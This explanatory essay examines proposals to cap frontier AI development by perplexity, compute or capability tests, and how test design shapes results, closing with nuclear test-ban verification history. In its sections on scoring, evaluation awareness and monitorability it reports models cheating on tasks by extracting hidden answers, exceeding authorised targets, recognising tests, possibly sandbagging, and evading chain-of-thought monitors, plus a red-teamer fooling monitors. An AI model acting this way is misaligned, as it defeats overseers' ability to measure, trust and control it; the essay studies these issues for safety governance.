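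OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and Pachocki says the groundbreaking results began when the company moved to the model at 0.76. He does not claim that anyone could have predicted this from the loss. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that this range is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants the industry to adopt.

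Pachocki proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not pass the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of such a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that he eventually wants a framework of successive limits, each with its own requirements.

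An agreement of this kind needs two measurements, one of the model and one of its monitoring, and so far only the first has a unit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Two developers could agree on a precise measurement showing that a model had reached the limit and then argue for months about whether its monitoring was good enough for work to continue.

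Pachocki wants a limit soon because he thinks AI could rapidly produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years, and a capable model might find many of them quickly. He expects AI to help with research on monitoring too, but probably not enough to keep pace. According to a footnote reported by the Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its models' loss during 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

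### The case for perplexity, and the comparison with compute

No single benchmark works for every model from GPT-2 to the present, because most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests of GPT-2's time. Loss on held-out text doesn't depend on a list of questions that a model can finish, and OpenAI has been able to plot it on one scale from GPT-3.5 to the present.

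A loss limit applies to the model itself, and Pachocki says in a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained* that it would work "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". It can also take effect during pretraining, when a developer can watch the loss fall and stop at an agreed value. Most tests of what a model can do have to wait until later training has made it usable.

The main alternative with these advantages is a cap on training compute, measured in operations, which existing laws already use. Compute is in some ways the better unit, because a developer can calculate it before training starts, without test text or a tokeniser. But a compute cap loosens as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, the cap allows a model that would previously have needed twice the permitted amount. A loss limit doesn't loosen in this way, because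 better algorithms lower the loss.

This weakness already matters in practice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, many far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Those models fall below the figure in the California and New York laws. Kaplan's disclosure is also hard to reconcile, at least for Anthropic's models, with the critic's estimate of about 10<sup>27</sup> operations for today's frontier models.

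### Tokenisers and bits per byte

Developers don't all split text into tokens in the same way. The tokeniser, the program that splits the text, may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at one company and 200,000 at another. A larger vocabulary usually gives fewer and longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model's knowledge of the text is the same. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* gives the extreme case of a model that predicts single characters, which can have a much lower perplexity than one that predicts whole words without being any better.

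The remedy is to divide the total prediction error by the length of the raw text, which is the same for everyone. Computers store text in bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes one byte. Dividing the loss by ln 2, about 0.693, turns it from natural units into bits per token. Dividing again by the average number of bytes per token gives bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss / ln 2 / bytes per token.

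Take two models tested on the same text.

| | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.154 | 0.289 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 4.6 | 1.270 | 0.276 |

Model A has the lower loss per token, but Model B is the better predictor because an encoder using it would need about 4 percent fewer bits to store the text. An agreement that set its limit at a loss of 0.85 per token would restrict only Model A, while a limit of 0.28 bits per byte would restrict only Model B.

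Bits per byte corrects for the tokeniser but not for the choice of text. A model trained mostly on code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally able model trained mostly on books. A model that scored well above the limit on OpenAI's code might also fall well below it on medicine or chemistry. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) addresses a version of this problem by measuring how well models fit 546 separate domains of text, instead of one large pool. Developers could agree on a similar mixture and on the weight of each part. But a public test set will eventually end up in some developer's training data, and if the test set were private, like OpenAI's code, its owner would know better than its rivals what was in it.

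So far two developers have managed a direct comparison. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base, in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He described this as in the same ballpark as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 0.83. The comparison was possible because OpenAI let Microsoft use its evaluation set and the two companies' models have the same tokeniser. Suleyman called the access "a special case" and expected other comparisons to need bits per byte and different test data.

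The two companies are unusually close, since Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and has a licence to its intellectual property until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia* (2026). The result therefore shows that a shared measurement is technically easy between partners, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would give the same code to Anthropic or Google. It also depends on both companies having kept this code, and near copies of it, out of their training data.

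Exame reports that pretraining Microsoft's model, which it calls MAI-Base-2, took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. If each processor sustained 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, the run used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The true rate could be twice that, which would put the total near 10<sup>26</sup>. Either way, a law with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations could plausibly fail to cover a base model that predicts code about as well as the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

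### The flat stretch in OpenAI's curve

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss results differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The loss then dropped quickly, beginning with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies how AI performance grows with computing power, is concerned that this pattern comes from the way loss was measured. thezvi doubts it but accepts that it is possible.

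A change of tokeniser may have introduced an error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokeniser than GPT-4o and its successors, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. Suppose the newer tokeniser cuts the same code into 3 percent fewer tokens. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would then correspond to 0.877 on the older scale, so what looks like almost no change from GPT-4's 0.91 would be a modest improvement. OpenAI could settle this by republishing the curve in bits per byte.

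Another concern is the amount of held-out text, which OpenAI admits is small. If −ln p varies from token to token with a standard deviation of about 2 and the tokens are independent, the average loss has a standard error of 0.02 on 10,000 tokens and 0.002 on a million. Neighbouring tokens are related, which makes the error larger, but two models tested on the same text share much of that error, which makes a comparison between them more reliable. Chance could easily explain a gap of a few thousandths, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 unless the test is tiny. A bias towards one kind of text is harder to rule out, because a training mixture with much more code would lower the loss on OpenAI's code without lowering it as much on other text.

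Much of the flat stretch appears to be real. Ord wrote in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that developers had made very little progress in scaling up pretraining since GPT-4, apart from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon retired. In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with their latest large training runs. It also described a rival explanation, that the large models worked well but cost too much to serve, so companies used them privately to improve smaller ones. If that is right, a curve of released models partly reflects what companies chose to sell, and a limit would have to cover unreleased models too.

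### How capability can rise at the same loss

During the flat stretch, OpenAI's models became far more capable. The company trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well, and taught them to reason at length before answering. Pachocki concedes that this reasoning drastically increases capability without changing the measured perplexity. The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, and Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, loosely links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. The difference roughly indicates how much progress a limit on base models might not have prevented, though some reasoning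 models may also have had better base models.

Kaplan made the same point by comparing individual OpenAI models' losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of that index. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has a loss of 0.902, but their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. On Epoch's similar scale, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to about a year and a half of frontier progress. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but an index score of only 137. A limit barring losses below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan reported the same pattern at his own company, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

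A developer could therefore technically keep its promise by ending pretraining just short of the limit and putting the rest of its computing power into reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools. It could also move some of the text prediction into a later stage of training and argue that the base model never crossed the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that algorithmic progress can make the stages harder to tell apart. An agreement could close this loophole by counting the lowest loss that any version of the model reaches.

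A developer could also use less honest methods, such as removing code that resembles the test from the training data. Or it could have the model reserve 5 percent of its probability for tokens chosen at random, which would raise the loss by about 0.05, from 0.76 to 0.81 for example, and then remove the handicap after the test. Developers have an incentive to score worse on this metric, rather than better as with most metrics, and they can nearly always make a model perform worse. Kaplan invoked Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

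How much a loss limit would slow capability depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve a fixed base model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark data on OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more computing at answer time. Developers could manage such increases because they started from very little, but Ord expected further increases to become impractical soon. If Ord is right, a developer held at a fixed loss would have to rely mainly on longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive. Capability would still rise, but each gain would take more computing, which might be enough for an agreement about pace. However, newer training methods may need less computing than the ones he studied, and Kaplan still treats large-scale reinforcement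 learning as a way to improve models significantly.

Kaplan also thinks that a cap on pretraining could make models less safe, because developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks can teach a model to chase the score or pursue aims its developer did not intend. He cited automated misalignment scores from Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents that report a model's test results. Lower scores are better, and they fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These scores are weak support for his argument because the differences are modest and, as Kaplan cautioned, models have become better at recognising when they are being evaluated, so part of the improvement may be limited to how they behave during tests.

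### The unknown floor and the missing link to danger

No model can reach a loss of 0, because some of what programmers write can't be predicted from what came before. Nobody knows how much, so nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, progress in perplexity will appear to slow, while smaller gains will correspond to larger increases in intelligence.

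That makes it hard to space a series of limits. Suppose what matters is the avoidable loss, the part above the floor. With a floor of 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 48 percent of the avoidable loss, and a further fall to 0.69 would remove 44 percent of what was left. With a floor of 0.30, the same two steps would remove 25 and 15 percent. So the step of 0.07 that may come next is either almost as large as the whole fall since GPT-4 or much smaller, and we can't tell which from the published figures. Developers who set limits at even intervals could end up allowing larger and larger jumps.

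Even when its floor is known, a loss does not identify any particular danger. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that compression of a test text does not correlate cleanly with real-world risk, and that perplexity does not indicate what an agent will do once it has the credentials to use outside software. He prefers to test whether models complete tasks, respect limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments, although the results of such tests depend heavily on how the tester runs them. thezvi questions how much of the jump in mathematics came from the lower loss, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. The effect of lower loss cannot be separated from that of other changes over the same period using a single sequence of one company's models.

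Pachocki accepts that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, but he argues that entirely new abilities tend to follow when it improves, including ones nobody has written a test for. If he is right, perplexity is useful where task-based tests are weakest. His argument supports caution about large falls in loss in general, but it is not a reason to prefer a limit of 0.70 to one of 0.73.

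### How other developers and METR staff responded

Suleyman gave Microsoft's full support to OpenAI's transparency initiative, saying that coordination is one of the hardest parts of AI safety and that small practical steps help. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing. A colleague who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure it was exactly the right metric but thought it "directionally much better than just compute". He reasoned that a large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a count of operations doesn't capture.

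thezvi called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their own figures, and argued that these need not be comparable at first, because the most useful information is how the loss changes between models of the same family. This suggests a more modest kind of agreement. Each developer could promise to pause for new safeguards after a stated fall from its own previous best, on its own held-out text, without having to settle on a common tokeniser or data set. Equal falls would still not mean equal progress, for the reasons that make the floor a problem.

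Anthropic answered with figures four days later, although thezvi had expected securities law to delay them until mid-December. Kaplan published the pretraining loss curves of successive Claude models and praised OpenAI for sharing such rare data. But he considered pretraining loss insufficient for containing frontier risks, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. According to IT之家, he would combine capability indices applied after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successor.

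Kaplan's objection is decisive against a limit on perplexity alone. But Pachocki had proposed using perplexity with other measurements, in which case the effect depends on how an agreement combines them. Kaplan's figures can illustrate this if we assume hypothetical limits of 0.88 on loss and 140 on the index.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Past the loss limit? | Past the index limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
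| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |

The duty applies to o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 if passing either limit triggers it, but to none of the four models if a model has to pass both. The word "and" in a proposal to use perplexity and other measurements therefore leaves it almost entirely unclear how strict the limit would be.

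The companies agree more about monitoring than their choice of metrics suggests. Kaplan agreed that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it in the chain of thought, and said that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it writes there when asked to. This gives some support to a limit on pretraining in particular, because a lower loss may weaken the monitors developers rely on. Kaplan, however, thinks developers can still catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen separate monitoring models in proportion to the growth of their main models. Pachocki wants a successor to the present monitors before developers pass the first limit.

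## How the rules for running and scoring a test change its result

Kaplan would rather test finished models than limit their pretraining, but a finished model has no single score. Its score depends on which tasks the tester chooses, what software the tester puts around the model, how much computing and how many attempts the tester allows, and how the tester marks the answers and combines the marks. In 2025 and 2026, competent testers' choices at each of these steps changed results substantially, sometimes enough to cross a plausible threshold.

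### Choosing tasks and fitting a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses capability in a unit most people understand. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model would have a 50 percent chance of completing. This length indicates how hard the task is, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

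METR has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. For most of them it paid professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of their successful times. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

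p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. With those values, the curve predicts the model would succeed on 37 percent of 30-hour tasks. Because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, its tasks cover very little of the range in which the model mostly fails, and its estimate of h depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

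Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and these failures raised its measured time horizon. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so the predicted success rate falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. If the suite had plenty of 50-hour and 100-hour tasks, failures on those would keep the curve from flattening in this way.

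With so few long tasks, each one also has a large effect on the result. About 15 percent of the suite is public. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Either estimate is therefore reasonable, but a ten-hour threshold would apply to the model only if the public tasks are counted. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that correcting for this could lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent, though it is very unsure of the correction.

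In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, had noted that only 14 samples covered the one-to-four-hour range, where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell. The topics of those samples were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps unintentionally. Results also depend on the subject of the tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

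### The harness and the budget

A model's score can depend on the harness, which is the software, tools and instructions that a tester puts around the model. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on these games with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

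ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives every developer's model the same plain interface in its Standard harness. The model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before acting, had a large effect in one harness and almost none in the other.

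| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI prefers the changed settings because customers get them in its products. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage without them, and wants a test that treats all providers alike. It now publishes both results.

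OpenAI's argument is stronger for a safety limit, since anyone who misuses a model will use the best harness they can find. But developers would still need a common harness to compare their models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent.

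Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to pick a harness and fix spurious failures, then runs the main test. OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Without such access, a tester may record a model's refusal as an inability to do the task.

A tester can't assume that the highest setting is the strongest. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. Spending limits can also favour one harness. The Standard runs cost between about $26,000 and $50,000 each, and the Provider Adapter runs between about $17,000 and $23,000. If an agreement had set a limit of $20,000 per run, four of the six Provider Adapter runs could have finished, but none of the six Standard runs.

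Reproducing a known result before testing anything new is a useful check. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, did this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, reproducing OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4 in its own setup. It also documented its hardware, because infrastructure may affect coding results.

### One attempt or several

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, its average score would be 50 percent, but a tester who gave it six attempts at each task and counted any success would report 66 percent.

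Human baselines also depend on how successes are counted. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that teams of people averaged about 30 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, after an adjustment for difficulty, but 52 percent when a problem solved by any team counted as solved. The right rule depends on the danger. An attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked may try a hundred times, so a test of hacking should probably count any success. For a task where the first failure would alert the defenders, the success rate on a single attempt is more informative.

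### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

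| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. An agreement with a 24-hour threshold would have had to rely on one of the measurements. The model would have been below the threshold under METR's standard method and above it under either alternative.

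Each way of handling cheating has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a model can score lower because it cheats more, which would give its developer more room under a safety limit based on that score. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes assumes that a model that found the answer by cheating could have done the work, although finding the answer may itself show a dangerous skill. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so the tester shares some responsibility for the rate. The parties could require the tester to close the loophole, repeat the task and report the cheating separately. This would lengthen an evaluation that already takes METR at least one or two weeks.

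### Faulty tasks and answer keys

A model can also fail because the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and hidden tests check whether a model's fix works. OpenAI reviewed the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Its report *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) stated that at least 59.4 percent of them had material faults. One test required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

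OpenAI found faulty tests in about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The best published score was 80.9 percent, so the faults could account for much of the remaining 19 percent. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Because faulty tests lowered scores and remembered answers raised them, nobody can work out the true score from the total.

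OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a panel of software engineers judged 249 broken. The difference of 49 tasks is nearly 7 percent of the public tasks, so parties to an agreement could still dispute how many tasks are broken even after two careful reviews.

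The best model had reached 80.3 percent on these coding tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

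Expert-written questions have also contained errors. FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems by Epoch AI. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI had estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports in its summary *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly intact. Stable rankings are enough for comparing models, but if an agreement sets a threshold at a fixed score, a correction could move a model across it without any change to the model. Rivals might also object that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

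The scoring method affects the result even when the tasks are sound. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically.

### Combining the scores

The final step is to combine many results into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On a version of the index restricted to software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A limit of 165 would therefore have restricted only Astra on the full index and only Fable 5.1 on the software version. If the parties care most about AI that speeds up AI research, they have reason to give software more weight, but both companies would know in advance which of them that would favour.

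### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Repairing broken tasks or running more attempts doesn't solve this problem. More attempts average out chance, but they don't remove a bias that affects every attempt.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason substantially about its evaluation environment, and later models went further. Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without writing it down. Unwritten awareness is harder to detect because a tester who searches the model's written reasoning will find no sign of it.

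Good test results can be difficult to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. The score alone can't show whether the newer model had become much better behaved or had recognised the situation.

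In its report on Sol, METR found the model's fairly open misconduct reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It thought checking this would require deep access to internal systems, which testers ordinarily don't have before a release.

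Capability tests have a related weakness: a model can deliberately perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging. Zvi worried about sandbagging when GPT-6.2 Astra's results on some biology tests slipped slightly. He offered no direct evidence of it, and a small decline has many innocent explanations. But a developer under a capability limit would have little commercial reason to investigate such a decline.

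More realistic tests would help for a while, as would comparing test results with records of ordinary use. Neither solves the problem, because as models get better at understanding their surroundings, they will also get better at telling tests from ordinary use.

### When the test runs out

Even a good test may saturate before an agreement expires. On the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent, all within months. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. METR released its enlarged task suite at the end of January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. By May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

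A saturated test can still work for an agreement if the agreement's threshold is well within the test's range. METR's suite could probably show that a model with a 16-hour horizon had passed a two-hour threshold. It couldn't show whether a model had passed a later threshold of 100 hours, and a series of limits like Pachocki's would need new tests more often than an ordinary agreement comes up for renewal.

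Longer tasks also take more time to calibrate. If a tester had three people complete each of 30 tasks that take 200 hours, the human baseline would require 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person. The parties would then have to work out which score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold. They could run both tests on the same models, much as METR re-estimated 14 models when it changed its suite. But the old and new tests have to overlap in difficulty, so the work must begin before the old one saturates.

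### Monitorability needs its own test

Monitorability, OpenAI's proposed condition for passing the first threshold, needs an agreed procedure just as capability does.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence METR used to judge monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early that year. METR asked whether each company's best model could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, and whether the company had trained the model to make its reasoning look legible. It measured performance without written reasoning on four benchmarks and considered experiments on how misleading written reasoning could be. It concluded that models still relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work.

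A tester could measure part of this, for example by how far a model's score falls when it can't reason in writing. A large fall would suggest that the model needs reasoning that overseers can read, but it wouldn't show that the overseers would notice something wrong in that reasoning. To measure that, the tester could plant attempts at sabotage and count how many the monitors catch.

The result of a monitoring test would depend on its rules, such as whether the monitors have access to the attacker's planning. In an exercise by METR, one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

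Two developers who both promise to catch 95 percent of sabotage attempts could be promising different things unless they agree on who designs the attempts and how hard the attacker tries. They would also need a limit on false alarms, because a monitor could catch every attempt by flagging every session. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, its staff would have to review 10,000 innocent sessions daily. The number of planted attempts also matters, because a monitor that catches all of 100 could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

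In the latest published comparison, which Zvi quotes, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Zvi accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. A rival can't tell from this result how much monitorability OpenAI has lost, or whether the loss should stop the next model. A developer that wanted to proceed would also have an incentive to train its models until their reasoning looked clean to the monitor. An agreement would have to forbid this, because it could raise the score while teaching the model to hide its intentions.

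### What the agreement has to fix in writing

Two testers who have never met should be able to follow the specification and get the same result, apart from chance. The cases above suggest at least these terms:

| Part of the test | What the text has to fix |
|---|---|
| Model | Which version the tester receives, and whether its safeguards are off |
| Tasks | The version of the set, the number of tasks at each level of difficulty, who keeps them secret, and who may remove a faulty one |
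| Harness | A common harness for comparison, and a rule for finding the strongest available one |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and money, and which effort settings to try |
| Attempts | How many the model gets, and whether the average or any success counts |
| Scoring | How to treat cheating, refusals and technical failures |
| Combination | The weights, the fitted curve and the way to calculate the interval |
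| Test recognition | What signs to look for, and what happens to the result if they appear |
| Monitoring | Who plants the sabotage attempts, what the monitors see, and the permitted rates of misses and false alarms |
| Replacement | The score at which the parties retire the test, and the models they use to link it to a new one |

The harness is the hardest item to fix in advance. OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score by changing only two settings, and someone may find a similar improvement a month after the parties sign. If the agreement freezes the harness, the test will gradually underestimate what people can do with the model, but if testers can adopt any improvement, a developer could exceed the limit because of software it did not write. The parties could settle this by updating the harness on fixed dates and retesting models already in use, provided they also agree beforehand whether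 a model that exceeds the limit on a retest must be withdrawn.

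## How the superpowers disputed and calibrated nuclear test yields

A foreign government usually has to infer the size of an underground nuclear explosion from the tremors that reach distant instruments. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of such explosions. They then argued for more than a decade about whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit, and much of the argument was about how well the rock under a test site carries tremors. They made progress through calibration, which means learning how an instrument's readings relate to true size by measuring something whose size is known by other means.

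### What the experts agreed in 1958

Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to detect violations of a possible nuclear test ban. They had little difficulty with tests in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were harder because earthquakes produce similar waves and because, according to Physics Today, the experts had to extrapolate from a single explosion. That explosion was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test in September 1957. A kiloton is about the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT.

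*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes three competing designs for a monitoring network. The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take some 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 land posts with about ten seismic stations each, plus ten ships. He believed this network could identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion.

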